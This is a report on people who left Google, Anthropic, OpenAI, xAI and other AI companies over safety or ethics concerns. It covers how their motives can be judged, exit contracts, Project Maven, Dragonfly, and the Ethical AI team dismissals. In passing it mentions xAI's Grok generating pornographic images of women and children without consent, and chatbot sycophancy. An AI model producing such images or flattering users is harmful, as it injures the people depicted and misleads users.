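# Safety and ethics departures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and other AI companies

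## What counts as a safety-motivated departure, and how one becomes known

A safety-motivated departure is a voluntary exit from an AI company where the person leaving, or reliable reporting, cites concern about harm from the company's AI work as a reason. Since 2018, employees have left AI companies over military contracts, censorship, the treatment of ethics researchers, the use of other people's work as training data, weak protections against misuse, and the fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. An exit still counts if boredom or a better offer also played a part, since few people give up a well-paid job for a single reason.

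### The companies and their staff

Most of the cases come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, does most of its AI research at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models and grew out of a London start-up that Google bought in 2014. Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude. According to PBS, it has pitched itself as the more responsible of the leading AI companies since its founders quit OpenAI to start it in 2021. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and developed the Llama models. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing and has built OpenAI's models into many of its products. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023. In 2022 he had bought the social network Twitter, which he later renamed X. Twitter was never a frontier lab, and its AI work was mostly on the systems that rank and recommend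 posts. Stability AI, a London company, became known for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is absent from that list because its departures have a separate history. Departing researchers have directed most of their public criticism at OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) noted, while Anthropic had largely escaped it until September 2026. Many people have also left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune (2024) that resignations had decimated the company's safety researchers. OpenAI is relevant to the other cases mainly because its exit contracts drew attention to such terms across the industry and because some of its former staff founded or joined Anthropic.

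The people who leave do different jobs. Responsible-AI teams, also called ethics teams, work on fairness, bias, privacy and misuse in a company's products. They might test whether an image system makes more mistakes with dark-skinned faces. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. They often focus on systems that do not exist yet, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most tasks.

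Safeguards staff build the filters, monitoring and training that stop a released model from helping with serious harm. According to Landymore in the news site Futurism, the work of one former head of safeguards research at Anthropic included the causes of sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear), defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and an early "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Policy staff write the rules for acceptable use and deal with governments.

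Capabilities researchers, who make models more powerful, sometimes leave over safety too. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Such researchers know first-hand how fast models are improving and have no safety budget to defend, but they may know less about how well the safeguards work.

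### Four kinds of exit

| Kind of exit | Who ends the job | How outsiders usually learn of it | Can it be a safety-motivated departure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public resignation | The employee | A letter, post, essay or interview with a stated objection | Yes, if the objection concerns harm from the company's AI work |
| Quiet departure | The employee | The press, a profile page or a new job | Yes, if good evidence of the motive emerges |
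| Dismissal | The employer | Statements from either side, which often conflict | No |
| Loss of a job when a team is cut | The employer | Layoff announcements and press reports | No |

The line across the middle of the table matches a distinction in official statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Definitions* for its job turnover survey separates "quits", in which employees left voluntarily, from "layoffs and discharges", which the employer initiated. The second group includes both firings for cause and job eliminations.

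Only the first two kinds count as departures by choice, because only in those cases is leaving itself evidence of what the employee thinks. Someone who resigns gives up a salary and often shares. Someone who loses a job may have had equally strong objections, and may even have lost the job because of them, but the company made the decision. A dismissal can therefore be important evidence about the employer, but it is poor evidence of how many of its staff would resign.

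This report still covers dismissals and cuts because colleagues sometimes resign in response, as some did at Google after it dismissed the leaders of its Ethical AI team. Those resignations are voluntary and count in their own right.

Some departures are hard to classify. Google said the researcher Timnit Gebru resigned in 2020, but she said she was fired. Companies can also dissolve a safety team without ending anyone's employment. This may not show up in turnover figures, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not count a transfer within the same workplace as a separation.

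The news in one week of February 2026 included nearly every kind of departure. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* lists an Anthropic researcher's two-page letter, an OpenAI researcher's resignation in a newspaper essay, and amicable farewells from two co-founders of xAI. It also lists a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive in early January on grounds that she disputes, and the end of OpenAI's seven-person mission alignment team, whose leader stayed on under a new title. Tech Brew describes people responsible for keeping AI safe as "departing over ethical concerns". That fits the two researchers but not the xAI co-founders, whose farewells raised no objection, and it is at best a guess about the executive.

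### Evidence for a motive

Five kinds of evidence can help show why someone chose to leave, and some are much stronger than others.

The best evidence of why someone left is what they said at the time. The writer of a resignation letter knows their own motive and has not yet seen how the public will react. But letters can be vague. Landymore called the Anthropic researcher's letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Even a sincere letter shows only what its writer believed, and the writer can be wrong about whether the company's safeguards were inadequate.

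Later interviews come second. They give the same person's account, but people often remember events as neater than they were, and by then the person may have a new employer or a cause to promote. A journalist can partly make up for this by asking about what a letter left out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an interview published the day after Coxon announced his resignation, reported that he had quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it harder to explain his exit by money.

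Named colleagues rank third. They may have been present for the arguments, and they put their reputations behind what they say, but they are describing someone else's motives. Kokotajlo's remarks to Fortune are an example. The article lists eight safety researchers who left OpenAI, besides the two heads of its "superalignment" team. The list is strong evidence that the group shrank, but it doesn't establish why each of the eight left.

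Unnamed sources come fourth. A reporter may have good reason to trust them, but readers cannot tell whether a source worked with the person who left, heard the story second-hand, or has a grudge. Several independent sources in a careful newspaper are stronger evidence than one.

Timing is the weakest evidence that a departure was about safety. When two of xAI's co-founders left in February 2026, the company was facing a global backlash because Grok had generated pornographic images of women and children without consent. But CNN (2026) reported that the co-founders' reasons were not immediately clear, and quoted Musk as saying that a reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people". People also leave when a project ends or they receive a bonus, and at a company that is constantly in the news, almost any exit will come soon after some scandal.

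An invented case shows how the ranking works. Maya Lind tests safeguards at a lab named Norvane. In March the lab releases a model before her team has finished its tests, and in April her profile page shows a job at a university. At this point hers is a quiet departure with an unknown motive. She may have left in protest, but university posts take months to arrange. In May a newspaper cites two unnamed people who blame the release for her exit, which makes a safety motive plausible. In June a former teammate says on the record that Lind argued for a delay and lost. This establishes that she objected, but not that she left for that reason. In the autumn she tells an interviewer that the release was her main reason, and that she also wanted to live closer to her parents. Her exit now counts as a safety-motivated departure, but still a quiet one because she stated no objection when she left.

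Suppose her farewell email then became public. If she had written "I cannot defend how we tested this", that would be the best kind of evidence. An email containing only warm thanks would settle very little, because a contract might have barred her from saying anything else.

### What keeps people from speaking

Money first affects a departure through vesting, the schedule on which an employee comes to own promised shares. Carta's *Vesting*, a guide from a company that sells software for managing share ownership, describes the standard schedule as four years with a one-year "cliff", meaning that nothing vests in the first twelve months. A quarter of the grant vests at the end of the first year, and 1/48 each month after that. On a grant of 4,800 shares, an employee gets nothing if they leave after eleven months, 1,200 shares after twelve, and 1,800 after eighteen.

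Many companies give employees restricted stock units, which are promises of shares, and these may carry a second condition besides length of service. Carta's *Restricted stock units (RSU)* gives the example of a grant that vests only if the company lists on a stock exchange or another company buys it. Under such terms, a researcher with years of service may own no shares until one of those events happens. The sums can be very large. The Standard reported that Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

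Ordinary vesting gives employees a reason to stay. It does not by itself silence them after they leave, although those who keep their shares have an interest in the price. Non-disparagement agreements forbid former employees to criticise the company, and the ban may cover true statements. Employers often include one in the papers that departing employees sign in return for severance pay. Some agreements bind the company too. Others also forbid the former employee to reveal that the agreement exists, so outsiders cannot tell whether someone who stays silent has no complaint or is not free to voice it.

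OpenAI tied non-disparagement terms to vested shares. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Willison (2024), described exit papers that barred departing employees from criticizing the company for life and put all their vested shares at risk if they refused to sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and that the company would change the agreement, according to TechRepublic. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, called any link between non-disparagement terms and vested shares "highly unusual".

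Confidentiality agreements also restrict what people can say, since they cover information about the company whether or not it is unflattering. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected to them in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop bans on risk-related criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

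They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may break no law. California has since passed SB 53, which protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities but offers much less protection to someone who raises them publicly.

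Non-compete clauses restrict a departing employee's freedom to join or start a competing business. They affect where an unhappy researcher can work next more than what the researcher can say. They are a practical concern for staff in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) estimates that around 5 million employees in Great Britain have such a clause, typically lasting about six months.

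British courts will not enforce a non-compete clause unless the employer can show that it is reasonable, but the department worries that workers comply regardless. About half of the respondents in a YouGov survey thought their employer would probably enforce the clause. The loser of a court case also generally pays the winner's costs. Some employers instead use gardening leave, where they keep paying a departing employee who stays away from work. Either arrangement can delay the new job that would have alerted outsiders to a quiet departure. The British government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate, with details to follow in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026).

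The United States has no national ban on non-compete clauses, so state law decides whether they are enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission formally withdrew its non-compete rule in February 2026 (Orrick, *FTC revises three rules to conform with federal court decisions*, 2026). California, where Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, is among the states that ban most of these clauses, according to Husch Blackwell. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore usually join a rival immediately, while one in London may have to wait six months.

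Staff also hold back for reasons unrelated to contracts. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) cites research on insiders who fail to report misconduct because their values conflict with their loyalty or because they fear retaliation. Shared rewards may make this worse. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites evidence linking collective rewards to dishonesty in groups, and suggests that a rising company valuation could act as such a reward. The paper is about what staff would tell outside reviewers, so applying it to public criticism is a small extrapolation. A researcher who goes public may lower the value of shares that friends on the same team are waiting to sell.

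The signatures on the 2024 letter give some idea of the combined effect. Six of the eight former employees signed by name, while four of the five signatories who still worked at an AI company signed anonymously.

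## Google, 2018–2019: resignations over Project Maven, Dragonfly and the walkout

In the spring of 2018 about a dozen people left Google over a Pentagon contract. By the end of that year staff had also protested a censored search engine for China and how the company treated executives accused of sexual harassment. In all three protests a few people resigned while many more signed letters or walked out, so it is hard to tell what the resignations alone achieved.

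### Project Maven

The Pentagon had more drone video than its analysts could watch. In April 2017 Bob Work, then deputy defense secretary, founded Project Maven with the memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wanted software to detect and classify objects in the footage and alert analysts to them, first for the campaign against Islamic State. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, said the team was starting with 38 classes of object and hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

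Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets any time soon, but that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". Much of the later argument inside Google was about how different detecting objects is from selecting targets. Google stressed that its technology only flagged images for a person to review. Its critics thought that finding people for a drone operator to strike was too close to striking them.

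Google won its share of the Project Maven work in September 2017, under an 18-month contract through another company, ECS Federal. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had used this arrangement to conceal its role. Most staff outside the cloud division heard of the contract only in February 2018, and the press reported it in March. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff it was worth $9 million. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), later reports put the expected income at $15 million, growing to as much as $250 million. Greene admitted in an internal email that her figure was wrong, and said she had not corrected it because the correction would have leaked.

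Staff wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (letter reprinted in IT-Online, 2018). The Washington Times (2018) reported that more than 3,100 people had signed by 4 April. The total later passed 4,000, roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff according to Bloomberg.

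In May, Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning in protest, and called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Many of them wrote down their reasons, which colleagues collected in an internal document. The public learned of these accounts only through Gizmodo's unnamed sources, who included several of the departing employees.

Some who resigned thought that people, not algorithms, should do such potentially lethal work, or that Google should stay out of military work altogether. Others complained that executives had stopped listening. Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its troubles over diversity also played a part. One employee who resigned wanted to do more than complain internally and called leaving "the strongest possible statement". Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who had joined in 2011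 and left in April, told Bloomberg under his own name that managers had not communicated clearly about the contract or about how the military was using Google's software.

Laura Nolan, an engineer in Dublin who had worked at Google for nine years, later gave a fuller account to the Internet Health Report (2022). In late 2017 a colleague in San Francisco told her that her team would have to help build "air-gapped" data centres, which are physically cut off from other networks so they can hold classified information. When she asked why, he mentioned Maven. She raised her objections with nearly every senior person she could reach and signed the letter.

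Nolan worried at least as much about surveillance as about weapons. She described plans for a system that would let an analyst click on a house and see a timeline of its inhabitants' contacts. Such a system would go well beyond the object detection Cukor described, although Work's memo provided for extending the technology to other intelligence work if the first stage succeeded.

On 1 June Greene conceded to the protesters, telling cloud staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", as Alba reported in *Google Backs Away From Controversial Military Drone Project*. But Google would keep working on the project until March 2019, and according to The Intercept's sources it made no commitment to refuse other military AI contracts. In March 2019 The Intercept obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior vice president, said that another technology company would take over the work and run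 some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers.

Google's managers gave way to pressure from staff when they decided not to renew the Project Maven contract. Greene said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*. Wakabayashi and Shane's New York Times article, *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (2018), described the decision as an attempt to head off a rebellion.

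It is much less clear how much of that pressure came from the people who quit. The timing is some evidence that they mattered. Gizmodo wrote in May that the mounting pressure seemed to have done little to sway Google, and Greene announced the retreat within weeks of the resignations becoming public. But more than 700 academics had also written to demand that Google end the contract, and The Intercept had published the $250 million forecast the day before her announcement.

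The current and former employees who spoke to Bloomberg gave much of the credit to people who had stayed. Early in 2018 a group of engineers, later known as the "Group of Nine", refused to build the air gap that Google needed to win sensitive military contracts. One source said Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, postponed the feature, while another said the group only reduced its scope. Bloomberg's sources called the refusal a catalyst for the larger protests. The sources were anonymous and may well have sympathised with the engineers, but their account is plausible because refusing to do the work disrupts a project directly.

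Google had about 80,000 employees, going by Bloomberg's percentage, so it could easily replace a dozen people. If their exits influenced the decision, it was probably because managers feared more would follow and because the resignations put Maven back in the news. Nolan's exit cannot have contributed, because she left after Google had given way. She resigned because she thought the rules it then adopted were too weak.

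### The AI Principles of June 2018

Pichai published those rules on 7 June, in a post on Google's blog. He set out seven objectives: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be tested for safety, be accountable to people, respect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available only for uses consistent with the other six. He then listed four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

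- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks
- weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google said that it would not have bid for Maven if these principles had existed earlier, according to the NZ Herald. Yet Pichai's wording left room for similar work, since the principal purpose of software that picks out vehicles in drone footage is arguably observation, even if someone later uses the result to aim a missile. Nolan called the surveillance clause "the last straw" and thought it was nearly meaningless, because no treaty defines the norms and powerful states do as they like.

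Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. Under the seventh objective, reviewers were to consider whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something custom. This distinction helps explain how Google could reconcile the principles with supplying cloud servers to Maven's next contractor, an arrangement its internal ethics reviewers approved. In a companion post on Google's blog, Greene wrote that the company could not control every downstream use of its technology.

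Google published a policy, as the staff who signed the letter had asked, but it did not cover contractors, whom they had wanted included, and only Google could enforce it. Some of the people who resigned had also wanted an ethics policy. But when news of Maven first spread, before the letter or the reported resignations, a Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was already drafting "policies and safeguards". Protest may have sped up the policy and made it stricter, and the explicit ban on weapons appears to respond to the letter, but none of this can be traced to the resignations in particular.

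### Dragonfly

In August 2018, soon after Google adopted its new principles, The Intercept revealed that a group of employees had been secretly working on a search engine for China, known as Dragonfly, that would remove content about subjects such as human rights, democracy, peaceful protest and religion. Nearly 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest, according to Gizmodo. They asked mainly for openness about what they were building and a say in ethical reviews.

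Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist in Toronto, spent three weeks asking executives how far Google would go in meeting Chinese demands. He said nearly all of them replied "I don't know either" (Oman Observer, *Google's China plan spurs inquiry from US lawmakers, staff departures*). He told his managers that giving in to censorship and surveillance in return for access to the Chinese market was "a forfeiture of our values". He circulated his resignation letter inside the company on 20 August. MediaPost's *Former Google Scientist Asks Senators For Answers On China Censorship Search Project* dates his departure to 31 August. The Intercept later published the letter in full, so his motive is better documented than that of almost anyone who left over Maven.

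Poulson told The Intercept that resigning before the search engine launched gave him "some chance of impact", while waiting until the launch would leave him no chance of changing the decision. He expected others to reason the same way and was surprised when only a handful of people resigned. "It's incredible how little solidarity there is on this," he said.

In late September he wrote to the US Senate's commerce committee, two days before it was due to question Google and other companies about privacy. According to The Intercept, he told the senators that some employees might have "actively subverted" an internal privacy review of Dragonfly. He also argued that the project contradicted the AI Principles, which Google had published less than four months earlier. The exclusion covering human rights fits that argument best, although Google could have replied that a search engine's purpose is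 to find information and that China's government was responsible for the censorship.

Google never launched Dragonfly. In December 2018 Pichai told the House Judiciary Committee that Google had no plans to launch search in China. That month The Intercept reported that Google had cut the project off from an important source of data on Chinese searches, after members of its privacy team complained that colleagues had withheld information from them. In July 2019 Karan Bhatia, a Google policy executive, told a Senate hearing that the company had terminated the project.

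Poulson probably deserves more individual credit than anyone who resigned over Maven, though still only partial credit. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, concludes that his case changed no policy or law but led to Google having to answer questions in Congress. Six senators and at least fourteen human rights groups had already written to the company before he spoke publicly. The privacy team's complaint seems to have done more immediate damage to Dragonfly, and it came from people who still worked at Google. Poulson added a named witness with inside knowledge, which an open letter could not have supplied.

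Google now faced criticism from the opposite direction too. At a Senate hearing in March 2019, the acting defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff expressed deep concern about the company's conduct. Hawley (2019), in *Letter to Sundar Pichai, Chief Executive Officer of Google*, complained that it would not work with the US armed forces while it pursued lucrative projects in China. The protests against Maven and Dragonfly had the same roots inside Google, but in Washington the Maven protests made the company look unpatriotic, while Dragonfly made its principles look selective.

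Ross LaJeunesse, Google's former global head of international relations, published his account in an essay in January 2020. His job had included defending free expression abroad, and he had helped carry out Google's 2010 decision to stop censoring search results in China. He wrote that he had pressed for a company-wide human rights programme, that executives kept finding reasons to refuse, and that Dragonfly made the need more urgent. He said Google told him in 2019 that a reorganisation had left no job for him, and that after he hired a lawyer, it offered him a lesser role in return for his silence.

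Google said it had reorganised the policy team and offered him a post at the same level and pay, which he declined. His exit therefore falls between a resignation and the loss of a job. He published the essay while seeking the Democratic nomination for a US Senate seat in Maine, which gave him a reason to present himself as principled. His account supports Poulson's description of how Google handled human rights, but it came out after Google had ended Dragonfly, so it cannot have influenced that decision.

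### The walkout and the retaliation claims

The largest of the three protests was not about AI. In November 2018 more than 20,000 workers left their offices, according to TechSpot, after reports that Google had given executives accused of sexual harassment exit packages worth millions of dollars. The New York Times had reported on allegations against Andy Rubin, the creator of the Android phone software, who denied them. The organisers wanted Google to:

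- stop forcing employees to take harassment and discrimination claims to private arbitration
- commit to ending inequality in pay and opportunity
- publish a report on sexual harassment at the company
- create a safe and anonymous way to report misconduct
- have its chief diversity officer report directly to the chief executive, and put an employee representative on the board

A week later Google announced an action plan that made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault and promised better reporting, but gave staff no seat on the board. The plan was a response to the walkout rather than to resignations, since the two best-known organisers did not leave until the following summer.

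One of them, Meredith Whittaker, headed Google's Open Research group and had helped organise the protest against Maven. She had also co-founded the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the social effects of AI. She later criticised the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for failing to back earlier dissenters at Google. The other, Claire Stapleton, was a marketing manager at YouTube.

In an April 2019 internal letter obtained by Fortune (2019), Whittaker and Stapleton accused Google of punishing them. Whittaker said managers had told her to give up her work on AI ethics and her role at AI Now, Boing Boing reported. Stapleton said managers had told her she would be demoted, though they reversed this on paper after her lawyer intervened. Both said other organisers had suffered too.

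A Google spokesperson replied that the company prohibited retaliation and investigated every allegation, and that any changes to people's positions were not retaliatory. Google was denying a motive, which is hard for an outsider to establish. Stapleton and Whittaker knew what managers had told them, but not necessarily why. A reorganisation could explain one such change, but it is a less convincing explanation when several organisers of the same protest report similar treatment within months. However, nobody outside Google could check how many others in comparable jobs had also been moved.

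The two women led a town hall that about 10,000 people watched live or on video, according to an internal posting that Fortune saw, and hundreds joined a sit-in. Stapleton left in June. In her farewell post, reported by The Verge, she wrote that leadership had become "cagier, less satisfying" in how it handled hard questions. Whittaker left in July.

Google made no visible concession in response to either departure. Stapleton left in protest at how Google treated employees, so her exit falls outside the definition of a safety-motivated departure. Whittaker's comes closer, because her dispute was partly about whether she could keep studying the harm AI might do.

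### The end of the weapons pledge

The weapons ban was the most specific promise the 2018 protesters won, and it lasted more than six years. Google's principles page still listed all four exclusions in April 2024, with a warning that "this list may evolve". The company removed the list on 4 February 2025. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that Bloomberg staff had screenshots of the old version.

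In Google's *Responsible AI*, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, explained the change. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and international bodies now published their own frameworks, and that countries were competing for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". They announced three broad commitments to replace the seven objectives and four exclusions. These were bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration.

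Google's 2025 rules kept some of the 2018 content in a weaker form. Google still says that its work will stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and that it will weigh whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. But it dropped its two specific bans, on weapons and on surveillance that breaks international norms. An employee who objects to a military project can no longer say that Google promised not to build such things, and has to argue instead that Google weighed the benefits and risks wrongly, which managers can more easily dispute.

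Two weeks later, three Democratic senators objected in a letter to Pichai, reminding him that Google had written the principles after a backlash from its own employees (Senator Merkley's office, *Senators Markey, Merkley, Welch Press Google on Changes to AI Commitments*, 2025). Google did not restore the list, and it says the 2025 version of the principles still guides its work (Google, 2026).

Protest against Google's newer military work began with a letter, as it had in 2018, and some staff later resigned over it. In the spring of 2026 more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse classified AI work for the Pentagon, according to The Next Web. They argued that Google could not monitor how the military used its AI on air-gapped networks, the kind of system the Group of Nine had refused to help build. Google signed a new Pentagon contract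 anyway. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026) judged that the staff's leverage now looked limited.

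## Google's Ethical AI team after the dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Google employed its Ethical AI team to study the harm its AI might do. Between December 2020 and February 2021, two years after the Maven protests, it removed both of the team's leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Ghaffary (2021) reported for the news site Recode that at least four employees had resigned by June 2021 and cited Gebru's exit as a reason. Only two resignations from the team itself are documented, both in February 2022, after its members had spent more than a year trying to change Google from the inside.

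### The team and its two leaders

Mitchell, an expert in software that generates language from images, joined Google from Microsoft in 2016. The team began in 2017, when two colleagues who wanted to make Google's AI products more ethical asked her to manage them, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. She had recently co-written a study showing that commercial software for detecting gender in photographs was nearly perfect on white men but highly inaccurate on Black women. The team grew to about a dozen people, and its leaders persuaded executives to let them hire sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists.

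The team mainly did research, but Mitchell also wanted to influence products, and Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, describes several successes. Google's cloud division adopted the team's "model cards", short documents describing where an algorithm works well and where it fails. After a team member spoke quietly with a Gmail engineer, Google stopped the program from suggesting replies that assumed an engineer was a man. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face-recognition service to public figures and sell it only to vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs much more freely.

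Other parts of the company were less welcoming. In 2020 Gebru wanted to use data from Waymo, Google's self-driving car sister company, to test whether its software detected pedestrians equally well across skin tones. Bloomberg's sources said that meetings with lawyers and Waymo staff went on for months before she could start.

Gebru's departure followed a dispute over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper that she, Mitchell and three colleagues wrote with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and one of Bender's students. It surveyed the risks of large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text. These risks included the models' energy use and the prejudices they absorb from the web. In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice president, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru offered to take her name off if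 Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once she had made sure her team was stable. On 2 December Kacholia refused and ended her employment immediately, also citing an angry email Gebru had sent to a list for women colleagues. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the company respected "her decision to resign". He also said that she and her co-authors had given reviewers a day's notice instead of two weeks, and that the paper ignored too much relevant research (Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints both emails).

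Mitchell then used a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory, according to Simonite's sources. Google suspended her in January and fired her on 19 February 2021, citing "multiple violations of our code of conduct, as well as of our security policies". It accused her of removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she was trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

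Google clearly dismissed Mitchell, but it says Gebru resigned, while she says she was fired. If Google's account is right, hers was a safety-motivated departure, because she resigned over the company's refusal to explain why it was suppressing research on the harms of AI. Both sides agree that she had offered to leave later, on certain conditions, and that Google chose the date. Dismissal is therefore the better description, although Gebru had put her own job at risk by making the offer.

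### The petition and the team's demands

Colleagues first responded by signing an open letter protesting at Gebru's treatment. By 9 December it had more than 5,300 signatures, over 2,200 of them from Google employees, Fortune (2020) reported. Dastin and Dave (2021) reported in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* that nearly 2,700 employees had signed by late February. That was about 2 per cent of a workforce of more than 130,000. A larger share of staff had signed the Maven letter, but it concerned a military contract rather than a single researcher.

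On 16 December Alex Hanna, a researcher on the Ethical AI team, sent Pichai a letter of demands on the team's behalf. The team wanted Google to offer Gebru a more senior job, have Dean and Kacholia apologise to her, and publicly commit to academic integrity. According to Simonite, it also wanted Google to reassign Kacholia. In the letter, quoted by Fortune (2020), the team insisted that research on AI ethics must be free to "contest the company's short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas".

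Outsiders also put pressure on Google. Nine members of Congress wrote to the company. The diversity groups Black in AI and Queer in AI said they would refuse its money, and the main academic conference on fairness in AI suspended Google's sponsorship. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at a Canadian university, turned down a $60,000 research grant from Google. Among Dean's own staff, his approval rating on diversity and inclusion fell 27 percentage points in a year, to 62 per cent, according to polling data that Bloomberg saw.

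### Those who left by choice

Five people are known by name to have left by choice. Three had publicly objected to what happened to Gebru, a fourth left with "ethical concerns in mind", and the fifth, Samy Bengio, gave no such reason.

| Person | Job at Google | Last day | On the Ethical AI team? | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Baker | Engineering director, trust and safety | 19 January 2021 | No | Not known |
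| Vinesh Kannan | Software engineer | 2 February 2021 | No | Not known |
| Samy Bengio | Research manager | 28 April 2021 | Oversaw it until February 2021 | Head of a new AI research team at Apple |
| Alex Hanna | Senior research scientist | 2 February 2022 | Yes | Director of research at DAIR |
| Dylan Baker | Software engineer | End of February 2022 | Yes | DAIR |

David Baker had worked at Google for more than 16 years. In a letter dated 5 January, which he posted on LinkedIn, he wrote that Gebru's departure had "extinguished my desire to continue as a Googler" (KEYT's *Two Google employees quit over AI researcher Timnit Gebru’s exit*). The Tribune's *Two Google engineers resign over firing of AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru* quotes another passage accusing Google of professing a belief in diversity while overlooking "the conspicuous absence of many voices" inside the company.

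Kannan announced his exit on Twitter, writing that Google's mistreatment of Gebru and of April Curley, a diversity recruiter, had "crossed a personal red line I wrote down when I started the job", The Next Web reported. Curley later sued Google for racial bias, and the company agreed to pay $50 million to settle the case without admitting guilt, according to NewsOne.

These two men objected to how Google treated people, especially Black women. Neither of the quoted statements mentions harm from an AI system. Their resignations belong in this history because Gebru's job was to look for such harm, but they are stronger evidence about Google's management than about its AI. Ghaffary's count of at least four resignations includes an engineering director, presumably Baker, and an AI research scientist she did not name.

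Bengio had been at Google for 14 years and had managed hundreds of researchers. Gebru and Mitchell reported to him and regarded him as an ally. He had said he was "stunned" by what happened to Gebru. In February 2021 Google took the Ethical AI team away from him, and on 6 April he resigned (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021, *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*).

In his farewell email, Samy Bengio wrote that he was leaving for "other exciting opportunities" (Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings*). He did not mention Gebru or Mitchell, as The Daily Star's *High-ranking researcher resigns from Google AI team* pointed out. The closest he came to a hint was a line, quoted by Daily Dot, about how hard and important it was to organise a large team so as to promote, among other things, "diversity, and inclusion". The dismissals quite likely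 influenced him, since he had lost two senior colleagues and then part of his job. But he never said so publicly at the time, and Apple had given him a team to lead.

Hanna and Dylan Baker are the only people documented as having resigned from the team itself. Both published letters, which were reprinted together in *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022). "I am quitting because I'm tired," Hanna wrote. In most of her letter, Hanna, a sociologist, argued that Google maintains white supremacy behind a neutral front through its hiring, performance reviews and handling of complaints. She also recalled senior managers yelling at her and her colleagues for pointing out "the very direct harm that their products were causing" to a marginalised group. Because of that passage, her exit meets the definition of a safety-motivated departure, though she did not name the products.

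Hanna also disputed Dean's case against the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Dean had said that the review process drew on a wide range of researchers, social scientists and ethicists. Hanna wrote that she knew this to be false because she was one of only a handful of social scientists on the staff. She also cited an analysis by the Google Walkout group, which found that reviewers had approved nearly half of the papers in the system within a day of the deadline. If so, late submission was common and can hardly explain on its own why Google demanded that the authors withdraw this paper.

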